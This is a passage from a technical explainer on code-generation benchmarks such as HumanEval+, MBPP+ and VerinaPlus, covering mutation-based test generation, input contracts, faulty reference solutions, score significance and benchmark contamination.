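| 2 | [3, 2, 6] | 2, 3 | [2, 3], correct |
| 3 | [3, 2, 7] | 2, 3 | [2, 3], correct |
| 4 | [3, 2, 8] | 2, 3, 8 | [8, 2, 3], wrong |

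Four steps is close to the average distance in the pool, but here each of the four must raise the largest number in the second list. If each step chooses evenly between the two lists, among the four list rules, among the elements and between adding and subtracting 1, the probability that it does so is at most 1/24. This includes the case where the list rule inserts the raised number as an extra element and keeps the old one. The probability of four such steps in a row is at most (1/24)⁴, or about 1 in 330,000. The loop also gets no feedback that it is getting closer, because the faulty program returns the correct output for every intermediate input.

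VeriScale's rules for whole numbers could find this bug in one step, by doubling the 4 to get 8. The probability of that step is the product of 1/2 for choosing the second list, 1/4 for changing an element, 1/3 for choosing the 4, 1/2 for multiplication and 1/5 for the factor 2, or 1/240. How easily this bug is found depends heavily on 8 being twice 4. If the list had contained a 5 instead, doubling it would have given 10, which is not in the first list.

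Ingredient reuse doesn't depend on such a coincidence. One step can copy the 8 from the first list and either insert it into the second list or replace any element there with it. All of these changes expose the error. For instance, replacing the 3 gives [8, 2, 4], which shares 2, 4 and 8 with the first list. The program then returns [8, 2, 4] instead of the correct [2, 4, 8].

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. The three base inputs in the example contain the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. Assume that EvalPlus, when it mutates a number, replaces it with one of these five with probability 0.3, the value that Bai and colleagues use. The chance of adding an 8 to the second list in one step is then

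$$\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot0.3\cdot\frac15=0.015$$

where the two halves stand for choosing the second list and for choosing to insert or replace an element. That is 1.5%, about 5,000 times the probability of the route through four additions. A seed with an average family of 33 mutated inputs would have a chance of about 39% of producing such an input, if its descendants are as good a starting point as the seed itself. Other seeds for the same task add to that chance, and once an 8 is in both lists, many later descendants inherit it.

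Reusing whole lists would be even more direct. Copying the first list over the second gives [4, 3, 2, 8] twice, and the program returns [8, 2, 3, 4]. This also works on the base input with an empty second list, which the type rules can't extend. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the bug with an input of the same form, [6, 8, 1] twice, although ChatGPT may have written it directly as a seed.

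## How are invalid inputs removed and correct outputs obtained?

Mutated lists that both contain an 8 expose the bug in ChatGPT's common-elements program only if the task allows those lists as input and the reference solution returns the right answer for them. Otherwise, a correct program can fail the test.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) lists several reasons why a program labelled correct may fail a generated test. The test may expose a real edge case that the program handles wrongly. The program is not at fault in the other cases, where the test takes too long to run, breaks a hidden constraint of the task, or depends on something the task description leaves ambiguous.

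### Input contracts

Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The contracts are Python assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, which raise an error when the condition is false. EvalPlus then discards the input.

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) counted 92 tasks in HumanEval+ whose contracts check more than the input's type. One contract requires that a number is not prime, and another requires that a string contains only the characters 0 and 1. In 46 tasks the contract calls functions from Python's standard library, and in five it needs loops, conditional statements or helper functions.

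Whether an input is valid depends on the task. The malformed date 12-311999 is a proper test for a function that checks whether dates are valid, but not for a function that computes the weekday of a date. The input has the same type in both cases, so type-aware mutation can't determine whether it is valid for a given task.

### A correct program that fails without a contract

HumanEval's task 59 asks for the largest prime factor of a number n and tells the programmer to assume that n is greater than 1 and not prime. Here are two correct programs for it (the first assumes a helper function that recognises primes):

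```python
def by_search(n):
    largest = 1
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0 and is_prime(d):
            largest = d
    return largest

def by_division(n):
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            n = n // d
        else:
            d = d + 1
    return n
```

The first program tries every number from 2 to n − 1 and keeps the last prime that divides n. The second divides out small factors until only the largest remains. They give the same output for every valid input, but different outputs for some invalid whole numbers.

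| n | Search | Division | Valid input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 14 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | No, 13 is prime |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No, 0 is not greater than 1 |

Mutation turns the seed 15 into 13 by subtracting 1 twice. If the search program is the reference solution, the expected output for 13 is 1, and the division program fails the test even though its answer, 13, is more sensible. The contract `assert n > 1 and not is_prime(n)` prevents this by rejecting 13 because it is prime.

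As a side effect, the seed 15 can then lead only to 14 and 16, because both 13 and 17 are prime.

A contract that is too loose lets invalid inputs through, and correct programs may fail on them. A contract that is too strict discards valid inputs, possibly including the ones that would expose an error. Excessive strictness is harder to notice because it doesn't make correct programs fail.

Language models could take over some of the work of writing contracts. Richter and Wehrheim had three models, including GPT-5, write contracts for the HumanEval+ tasks from the task descriptions. They then used CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs violating a program's assertions, to look for inputs that a model's contract allowed but the hand-written one did not. It found such inputs for 10% to 12% of the contracts. When the prompt asked only for conditions on the output, it found them for 76% to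 82%, so the prompt needs to ask for conditions on the input too. CrossHair had only 60 seconds per contract and may have missed some faults. This check also does not detect contracts that are too strict.

EvalPlus discards invalid inputs, so its tests don't check how a program handles them. *ContractEval* (2025) points out that a program can pass every test and still accept inputs that a developer would expect it to reject. It extends HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to test whether programs reject such inputs.

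### How EvalPlus obtains and compares outputs

To get the expected outputs, EvalPlus runs the reference solution on every input that satisfies the contract.

Without a reference solution, a language model would have to write the expected outputs too, and it often gets them wrong. In experiments on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that test suites written by models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct programs. The remedy was to discard every suite that rejected a program known to be correct, which didn't have to supply the expected outputs itself. The remaining suites wrongly rejected at most 5% of correct programs and still caught 83% to 100% of wrong ones.

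By default, EvalPlus requires a program's output to equal the expected output exactly. In Python, the list [1, 2] does not equal the tuple (1, 2), so a program can fail by returning the right numbers in the wrong kind of container.

Some of MBPP's original tests required decimal results to match exactly, which is too strict because of rounding. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 rather than 0.3. EvalPlus therefore accepts a difference of up to 10⁻⁶, unless HumanEval states another tolerance for the task. A fixed tolerance suits results of ordinary size but is too loose for very small ones, since it accepts 0 in place of 0.0000005. Above about 8.6 billion, neighbouring floating-point numbers are more than 10⁻⁶ apart, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ alone accepts only exact matches.

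The program also has to recognise when to apply the tolerance. The test code in EvalScope's *humaneval plus*, a documentation page for a model-evaluation tool, treats an output as decimal if it is a single decimal number or a list or tuple containing only decimal numbers. The list [1, 0.3] does not qualify because 1 is a whole number. From the code, the default tolerance appears to depend on this check. If so, a correct program could fail on such a list because of rounding.

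EvalPlus also needs a time limit, since a faulty program may never stop. The original HumanEval allowed three seconds for all the tests of a task together, which would leave 3 milliseconds per test for a suite of 1,000. Liu and colleagues instead set a limit for each test:

$$T=\max(200\text{ ms},\;4\,t_{\text{ref}})$$

Here t_ref is the time the reference solution takes on the same input. A program has 200 ms to run if the reference takes 10 ms, and 400 ms if the reference takes 100 ms.

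According to EvalPlus's release notes, early versions had a stricter time limit, with a minimum of 50 ms and a factor of 2. A correct program that took 90 ms where the reference took 10 ms would have failed under that limit, but passes under the later rule. EvalPlus has since raised the minimum to 0.5 seconds and then to 1 second. Its documentation warns against running the tests on an overloaded computer, because timeouts then make the scores vary.

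Even a generous time limit makes speed part of correctness. Liu and colleagues cite finding the n-th prime Fibonacci number as a task that is hard for models because it requires an efficient program. A program that would eventually find the right number can fail this task, even if the task description never mentions speed.

### Eighteen faulty reference solutions

To find errors in HumanEval's reference solutions, Liu and colleagues wrote a new solution for every task and compared it with the original by differential testing. They found defects in 18 of the original solutions, 11% of the benchmark.

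| Defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 10 |
| Unhandled edge case, such as an empty list or string | 5 |
| Too slow on inputs of reasonable size | 3 |

One of the ten logic errors is in task 124, which asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The original solution has separate conditions for months with 31 days and months with 30, and it rejects a date if either condition is true. The condition for the 30-day months is:

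```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", much as arithmetic puts multiplication before addition. It therefore reads this condition as

```python
(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or day > 30
```

The limit of 30 days was meant for April, June, September and November, but it applies to every month. For 12-31-1999, the condition for the 31-day months is false, since 31 is neither below 1 nor above 31. In the condition for the 30-day months, the part in brackets is false because December is not in the list, but 31 is greater than 30. The whole condition is true, and the function rejects New Year's Eve. This condition alone rejects all seven valid dates a year that fall on a 31st. The fix is to put the two day limits in brackets:

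```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and (day < 1 or day > 30)
```

None of HumanEval's base tests exposed the error. EvalPlus generated 12-31-1999 automatically, and the new solution disagreed with the original on it.

An error like this does little harm as long as no test triggers it. But when the reference solution supplies the expected outputs, a new input that triggers the error produces a test with the wrong expected output. If the original solution were the reference, every correct date checker would fail on 12-31-1999, while a program with the same missing brackets would pass.

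The 15 defects other than slowness affect 9% of the tasks. ChatGPT's score fell by 9.8 percentage points from the base tests to HumanEval+. In the worst case, faulty reference solutions could have caused a drop almost that large even if ChatGPT's programs had no errors. Liu and colleagues therefore needed new reference solutions as much as new inputs.

Differential testing between an old and a new solution can't reveal an error that both share. Running the reference solution on the finished tests doesn't help either. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) notes that this compares the reference with itself, so the outputs always match and an error can survive indefinitely.

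### Corrections after release

EvalPlus has had to correct HumanEval+ repeatedly. Its release notes list these repairs by task number:

| Release | Contracts | Other repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.6 | 0, 3, 9, 53, 75, 129, 148 | Reference solution of 140 |
| 0.1.7 | 6, 116, 126 | Extreme inputs removed from 32 |
| 0.2.0 | 1, 2, 28, 32, 35, 99, 160 | Test cases of 0, 3, 9 and 148; task description of 114 |
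| 0.2.1 | | Expected-output check of 32 |

Together they cover 19 of the 164 tasks, and 17 of these needed a new or better contract. Release 0.1.6 repaired the contracts of four tasks, and release 0.2.0 repaired their test cases, perhaps because some inputs generated under the old contracts were still in the suite. Release 0.3.1, in October 2024, again improved contracts and expected outputs, without giving task numbers.

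Task 32 appears in three of the four releases. It asks for a zero of a polynomial, a value of x at which the polynomial equals 0. One of its examples is x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which has the zeros 1, 2 and 3. Comparing the program's answer with a single expected number would reject two of these, so a fair test has to substitute the answer into the polynomial and check that the result is close to 0. But when the coefficients are very large, even a tiny rounding error in x can make the result large. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) excluded this task and task 590 of MBPP+ from a study because their reference solutions failed the tasks' own tests.

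The repairs probably had little effect on the scores of strong models. Liu and colleagues report 76.2% for GPT-4 on HumanEval+, and a sample output in EvalPlus's documentation shows 76.8%, a difference of one task.

MBPP needed more drastic changes. It already included a hand-checked subset of about 427 of its 974 tasks. EvalPlus checked these again, kept 399 and corrected wrong reference solutions. It then raised the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5 and released the result as MBPP+. In April 2024 it removed another 21 tasks, most or all of them because MBPP's own tests were wrong, leaving 378.

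EvalPlus told users to expect scores about four percentage points higher on both the base and the extended tests. Removing 21 of the 399 tasks could alone explain an increase of that size. A model that passed 70% of the original tasks, or about 279, and failed all 21 of the removed ones would score 279/378, or 74%, on the rest. The same update also improved the expected outputs, which may account for some of the gain. Four points is roughly the smallest difference between two models that can be statistically significant on MBPP+, so comparing scores across the two versions can easily mislead.

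### Finding faulty tasks from models' results

Comparing models' results can also reveal faulty tasks without anyone reading them all. Better models should pass a good task more often, so if weak models pass a task and strong models fail it, the task itself may be wrong. crux-eval's *Eval Arena*, a 2024 project by Wang, Gu and colleagues, used this idea to search several benchmarks for suspect tasks.

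| Benchmark | Tasks that better models tend to fail |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.2% |
| HumanEval+ | 1.8% |
| MBPP | 4.0% |
| MBPP+ | 5.8% |

These shares, from crux-eval's results page, correspond to about 3 tasks in HumanEval+ and 22 in MBPP+. The share is higher with the extended tests on both benchmarks. New inputs that trigger errors in the reference solutions could explain the increase, although the difference of one task on HumanEval could also be due to chance.

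One member of the project inspected the ten most suspect tasks in MBPP and MBPP+ and found that seven were faulty. Task 459 had a wrong reference answer. In tasks 102, 581 and 615 the example contradicted the instructions, and tasks 87, 558 and 559 did not fully specify the required behaviour. The suspect HumanEval tasks all passed inspection. Because the ten MBPP and MBPP+ tasks were the most likely to be wrong, seven out of ten is not an estimate of MBPP's overall error rate.

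In June 2024, EvalPlus improved the reference solutions of tasks 102, 459 and 559 and credited Eval-Arena. EvalPlus's change list doesn't include the other four.

Wrong reference solutions can also reveal whether a model has memorised the benchmark. On tasks 459 and 615, three models, including CodeGen-6B, produced the incorrect reference solution, while most others gave the correct answer. A test based on such a reference rewards the models that memorised it and penalises those that solved the task.

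The same approach works outside programming. Stanford AI Lab used similar statistics to flag questions in nine benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. But the method can't find a faulty task on which strong and weak models do equally well, and it needs results from many models.

### Faults reported in 2025 and 2026

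More recent work has also found that some tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ check behaviour that the task description doesn't specify, so a program can follow the description and still fail.

Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write two programs for each of 540 tasks from the two benchmarks. Of these 1,080 programs, 110 passed the base tests and failed the extended ones. Two language models then judged whether the task description determined the output that the failed tests expected. For 68 of the 110 programs, or 62%, both judged that it did not.

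If that is right, most of the extra rejections in this experiment are not clear errors. The evidence is weak, though, because no human checked the judgments, and one of the two judges was the AI agent that ran the study and knew its hypotheses. A third model that rated the programs agreed with its own earlier judgment on only 7 of 11 repeated items. The 110 programs also come from only 56 tasks, so a few badly worded descriptions could have a large effect.

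Some support comes from Richter and Papadakis, who separately listed twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of them are among the tasks that Dong's 110 programs failed, and the two judges had labelled nine as undetermined.

MBPP's original reference solutions also seem to contain errors that its tests don't trigger. *Pramana* (2026) had groups of language models review programs from HumanEval and MBPP. The share of supposedly correct programs that the reviewers flagged differed by roughly 40 percentage points between the two benchmarks. The paper attributes part of this difference to real defects in MBPP's solutions, but could not separate their effect from that of a prompt that suited one benchmark better than the other.

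Newer benchmarks have similar faults. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks in which 87 had at least one defect, including seven whose reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which revises a benchmark of larger software-engineering tasks, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In one of these, the instructions led to the name "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ending, which the instructions didn't mention. An input contract can't fix this kind of fault, because the input is valid and only the required output is unclear.

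Comparing the reference with several independently written programs can reveal such cases. In an experiment described in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a reason to inspect the task, but it does not prove the reference wrong, since different models sometimes make the same mistake.

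A program assumed to be correct can also turn out to be wrong. On one task in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, new tests rejected 26 wrong programs that had passed before, along with three programs labelled correct. Manual inspection showed that the three labels were wrong. Neither the reference solution nor a program's earlier test results can settle such a disagreement, so someone has to decide what the task description requires.

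## How many more wrong solutions do the larger test suites detect?

### The 2023 experiment

In 2023, Liu and colleagues graded the programs that 26 language models wrote for HumanEval with the base tests and then with the extended tests of HumanEval+, and nearly every score fell.

Liu and colleagues collected the programs in two ways. With greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token, so it writes one fixed program per task. With random sampling, a setting called the temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. For most models, they sampled 200 programs per task at each of four temperatures (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), a total of 131,200 programs per model, and reported the best result for each k. To save time and money, they tested GPT-4 only with greedy decoding and sampled from ChatGPT only at 0.8.

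The largest falls they report, relative to the score on the base tests, are 23.1% for greedy decoding, 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. The 23.1% fall is for InCoder-6.7B, which dropped from 15.9% to 12.2%, only 3.7 percentage points. The percentages in the paper's text don't always match its table of scores. In the table, InCoder-1.3B's pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 7.9%, a relative fall of 21%, more than the stated maximum of 19.3%. The reductions below therefore come from the table.

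GPT-4's greedy scores on the 164 tasks were 88.4% with the base tests and 76.2% with the extended tests, which correspond to 145 and 125 tasks passed. The extended tests therefore rejected 20 of the 145 programs that the base tests had accepted, or 14%.

| Model (greedy decoding) | Accepted by base tests | Accepted by extended tests | Share of accepted programs lost | Wrong programs detected, base → extended |
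|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 13.8% | 19 → 39 |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13.3% | 44 → 60 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 11.7% | 44 → 58 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 6.0% | 47 → 54 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 85 | 70 | 17.6% | 79 → 94 |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 18.5% | 110 → 120 |
| InCoder-6.7B | 26 | 20 | 23.1% | 138 → 144 |
| StableLM-7B | 4 | 4 | 0% | 160 → 160 |

Across all 26 models, the base tests accepted 1,285 programs generated with greedy decoding, and the extended tests rejected 172 of them, or 13%. A few of these rejections may be wrong because HumanEval+ itself had faults, but the later repairs seem to have changed GPT-4's score by only one task.

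The extended tests doubled the number of wrong programs detected for GPT-4 but added only 4% for InCoder-6.7B. Most of a weak model's programs fail on almost any input, so a few tests are enough to catch them. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are subtle and take more tests to detect.

EvalPlus's documentation advises users to treat a small drop between the two scores as a sign of more rigorous code. This advice is misleading for weak models. StableLM-7B had no drop with greedy decoding because it solved only four tasks.

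The relative fall also changes with k, in opposite directions for strong and weak models.

| Relative fall | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| StableLM-7B | 4% | 17% | 25% |

Among 100 attempts at a task, ChatGPT usually writes at least one correct program, so the task still counts as solved when the extended tests reject the others. StableLM-7B's programs rarely pass. On many of the tasks it is credited with solving, only a few of its 200 programs pass, and if the extended tests reject them all, the task no longer counts as solved.

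The extended tests caught errors on tasks of every difficulty. The easiest tasks, such as adding two numbers, are also easy to test by hand. The hardest tasks for the models included splitting text into words under several conditions and recognising prime numbers, where a program must also handle negative inputs.

### Did the ranking of the models change?

Liu and colleagues also concluded that weak tests can rank models in the wrong order. In their main example, the open models WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama were no better than ChatGPT on the base tests but beat it on HumanEval+. This pattern holds for the greedy scores but not for the sampled scores.

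| Score (%) | ChatGPT | WizardCoder | Phind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, base tests | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Greedy, extended tests | 63.4 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Sampled pass@1, base tests | 69.4 | 61.6 | 71.6 |
| Sampled pass@1, extended tests | 62.5 | 54.5 | 67.0 |
| pass@100, base tests | 94.0 | 94.5 | 96.2 |
| pass@100, extended tests | 91.1 | 88.9 | 92.5 |

With greedy decoding, WizardCoder leads ChatGPT on HumanEval+ by 1.2 percentage points (two tasks), and Phind leads it by 3.7 points (six tasks). Could leads of this size arise by chance?

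When two models answer the same tasks, only the tasks that exactly one of them solves can separate them. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss. Suppose that Phind solved six tasks that ChatGPT failed, and ChatGPT solved none that Phind failed. The probability of such a one-sided result, in either direction, is

$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^6\approx 3.1\%$$

which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But if the split was seven to one, the probability of a result at least that uneven is already 7.0%. Phind's lead is therefore significant only if ChatGPT solved no task that Phind failed. That is unlikely for two models that each failed about a third of the benchmark. WizardCoder's lead of two tasks can't be significant with any split.

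Eval-Arena's comparisons of many pairs of models give similar results. On crux-eval's results page, the smallest significant gap on HumanEval+ is 6.7 points, or 11 tasks, and gaps of up to 9.8 points are sometimes not significant.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two models that answer each task once:

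$$\text{SE}(A-B)\approx\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

Here p is the accuracy of the models and N is the number of tasks. With p = 0.65 and N = 164, the standard error is 3.7 points, and a difference has to be about 1.96 times as large, or 7.3 points, to be significant. The formula doesn't include the number of tests per task, so giving each task 80 times as many tests makes the grading of each program more accurate but does little to reduce the noise in comparing models.

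For HumanEval, Wang estimates that averaging over many programs per task lowers the smallest detectable difference between similar models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. The sampled pass@1 scores average over 200 programs per task, and on both test suites Phind ranks first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third. At pass@100, WizardCoder even moves in the opposite direction to the claimed change, from slightly above ChatGPT to below it. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since ChatGPT had one temperature and the open models had the best of four, but it doesn't support the claim.

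The paper's other two examples are even weaker. SantaCoder overtook InCoder-6.7B, and Vicuna-7B overtook InCoder-1.3B, each by a single task under greedy decoding. In the sampled pass@1 scores, SantaCoder and Vicuna-7B were already ahead on the base tests.

crux-eval also estimates how large the typical gain from doubling a model's size is compared with the noise. This ratio is 1.12 on HumanEval and 0.50 on HumanEval+. On MBPP it falls from 1.98 to 1.66 with the extended tests. The larger suites therefore don't seem to make it easier to tell models apart, even though they catch more wrong programs. The falls in the scores don't have the same problem, because both suites graded the same programs.

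### How far do scores fall on MBPP+?

The extended tests of MBPP+ roughly quadruple the number of tasks that no model in crux-eval's collection can solve, from 2.4% of the 378 tasks (about 9) to 9.5% (about 36). On about 27 tasks, then, the extended tests rejected every solution that the base tests had accepted. On HumanEval, the extended tests raise the number of unsolved tasks only from six to seven.

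Even a system that combined the best answers of all these models would fall from 97.6% on MBPP to 90.5% on MBPP+. Some of the 27 tasks lost may be hard, but a wrong expected output can also make every model fail, and MBPP+ has more suspect tasks than HumanEval+.

In a more recent experiment by Dong, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by about 10 percentage points across the two benchmarks combined, though most of that drop may not reflect clear errors.

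Small open models still fail many of the problems in MBPP+ and HumanEval+. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The models scored between 46.0% and 71.2% on MBPP+ and between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+. Three of the four scored lower on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+.

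Readers comparing MBPP+ scores need to check which tasks and tests were used. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) describes the older set of 399 tasks, while most recent work uses 378. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps—or One* (2026) uses the 378 tasks but runs only their base tests. The paper states this, but copying its "MBPP+ task set" figures into a table of MBPP+ scores would mix results from two different test suites.

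### Recent models are close to the ceiling

GPT-4 had the best greedy score on HumanEval+ in Liu and colleagues' experiment, at 76.2%. By 2026, much higher scores were common. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks called Thinkingbox-Bench, also tested eight models on HumanEval+, giving each model five attempts per task. A program had to pass both the base and the extended tests.

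| Model | HumanEval+ pass@1 | 95% interval | Tasks solved in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.2% | 92.0–98.2% | 94.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 91.1–97.8% | 94.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 90.5–97.6% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9% | 90.6–96.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.3% | 89.3–96.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 89.2–96.1% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.6% | 88.8–96.0% | 89.0% |
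| o3-pro | 90.7% | 86.2–94.8% | 88.4% |

The top seven models score within 2.7 points of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably with 164 tasks. On Thinkingbox-Bench, where a model has to gather information from a simulated user and update records correctly, the same eight models score between 19% and 67%. Giving the models a Python interpreter to test their code before answering changed their HumanEval+ scores by no more than 1.7 points in either direction.

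The high scores also limit how many more wrong solutions the extended tests can detect. Claude Opus 5 passed both suites in 95.2% of its attempts, so its score on the base tests alone can be at most 4.8 points higher. GPT-4's was 12.2 points higher in 2023. The gap for Claude Opus 5 is probably smaller than 4.8 points, because the base tests also catch some of the remaining errors.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) had several models write programs for 24 HumanEval tasks and graded them with EvalPlus's inputs. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 2 of 72 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 3, GPT-5.3-codex failed 6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 9. The paper attributes these failures to ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one number too early, and argues that any test that reaches the faulty code would catch them. Hundreds of extra inputs therefore add little.

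The gap also appears in smaller models. *Stable-DiffCoder* lists WeDLM-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at 75.0% on HumanEval and 68.9% on HumanEval+. The extended tests rejected 10 (8%) of the 123 solutions that the base tests had accepted.

The best models' failures are concentrated on very few tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 155 tasks in all five attempts and failed 43 of its 45 attempts at the other nine. Claude Opus 5 also had nine tasks that it didn't solve every time, and it failed 39 of 45 attempts at them. Occasional slips would be spread over more tasks, as they are for GPT-5.4, whose 50 failures fall on 19 tasks. Failing the same task almost every time suggests that the model consistently misreads the description, or that the tests require something that isn't in the description. If the second explanation holds for several of these tasks, the highest realistic score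 on HumanEval+ is below 100%, and the best models have nearly reached it.

Small differences between published scores mean even less when the prompts differ. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 sets of instructions, which varied the answer format, the persona and the urgency of the request. GPT-4o scored between 75.0% and 87.8%, and o3-mini between 59.8% and 91.5%. GPT-4.1 varied least, by 6.1 points. Changing the instructions alone can therefore shift a score by as much as the extended tests did in 2023, so comparing a base score from one paper with an extended score from another can't show how many errors the extra tests found.

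### What can contamination explain?

HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a model trained on its solutions may repeat them instead of solving the tasks, a problem called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this in four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other tasks from the same benchmark that were not in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered HumanEval's task 66 and then reproduced tasks 67 to 70 in order, including their reference solutions and a typo from the original.

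The table shows the share of each benchmark that a model reproduced with both the full task description and the exact reference solution.

| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

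The low figures for HumanEval+ are not evidence that it is uncontaminated. It has the same tasks as HumanEval, but EvalPlus rewrote the reference solutions, and a match requires EvalPlus's exact code. A model can therefore reuse a memorised HumanEval solution on HumanEval+ without producing a match.

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 original solutions. A model that repeated all the original solutions would score 100% on the base tests. Even if the extended tests exposed all 18 defects, the model would still pass the other 146 tasks and score 89% on HumanEval+. The 11-point drop would come entirely from errors in the original solutions.

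Bai and colleagues suggest that mutation can reduce the effects of leakage, because a model is less likely to have memorised newly generated tests. New tests can catch a program that only stores the expected answers, such as the one in MBPP that recognised only the number 383, but they don't help when the memorised solution is correct, because it passes the new tests too.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100% on HumanEval, but only 3.7% when *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted every reproduced task as wrong. The 3.7% is a lower limit, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without having seen them. The two models with little detected leakage lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points from their averages over 20 benchmarks, so a strong average doesn't depend on this kind of memorisation. For the eight models tested in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, nobody outside the companies knows how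 much of a score above 90% comes from memory, and the paper says it can't rule out contamination.

### VeriScale

VERINA, a benchmark for the Lean language, is harder for strong models. Models have to write specifications as well as programs. A specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for a given input. For a sorting function, the postcondition might require the output to be in ascending order and contain the same elements as the input.

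Testing a specification takes more than valid inputs and correct outputs. A specification that accepts everything would pass such tests, so the benchmark also needs invalid inputs and wrong outputs that a good specification should reject. In May 2026, Bai and colleagues used VeriScale to produce all of these for VERINA, in four steps:

1. GPT-5.3-Codex writes candidate inputs for each task. The prompt asks for both valid and invalid ones, especially near the boundary between them. Type-aware mutation then produces more.
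2. Lean sorts the candidates with the help of the task's own precondition. It first checks that an input has the right form, then tries to decide whether the precondition or its opposite holds. If neither attempt succeeds, a tool searches for counterexamples to each. VeriScale discards inputs that remain undecided.
3. For each valid input, the reference solution supplies the correct output. The invalid inputs become tests that a specification's precondition should reject.
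4. Six older models write specifications for each task, and GPT-5.3-Codex looks for gaps in them. It writes up to five programs per specification that are wrong but still satisfy it. VeriScale runs them on the valid inputs and keeps each output that differs from the correct one and that the flawed specification accepts.

If GPT-5.3-Codex can't find a gap in the fourth step, VeriScale removes some conditions from the correct specification to create an easier target. For a sorting task, one of the wrong programs returns a list of zeros with the same length as the input. A postcondition that checks only length and order would accept it.

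The result, VerinaPlus, has 83 times as many test items as VERINA and cost $58.89 in model fees. Bai and colleagues also made a smaller version, VerinaLite.

| Average per task | VERINA | VerinaPlus | VerinaLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs with correct outputs | 5.9 | 370.1 | 52.3 |
| Wrong outputs | 12.7 | 1,114.0 | 202.4 |
| Invalid inputs | 0.7 | 119.0 | 15.8 |

The headline factor of 83 mostly reflects wrong outputs, which make up 69% of VerinaPlus. Valid inputs make up 23% and invalid inputs 7%.

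VerinaLite keeps the valid inputs that expose the most wrong programs. The list [0, −1, −2, −3, −4], for example, exposes six of seven wrong sorting programs. The seventh reverses the list, which gives the correct result for this input. For invalid inputs, VerinaLite keeps examples of common violations, such as empty lists. The models' scores on VerinaLite were close to their scores on VerinaPlus. Checking programs took 1.5 times as long with VerinaPlus as with VERINA, and 1.05 times as long with VerinaLite. Checking specifications took 1.8 and 1.38 times as long, respectively.

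All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested did worse on VerinaPlus, for both programs and specifications. Their main example is GPT-5.5.

| GPT-5.5 | VERINA | VerinaPlus | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 96.83% | 86.24% | 10.59 | 10.9% |
| Specifications | 68.78% | 44.44% | 24.34 | 35.4% |

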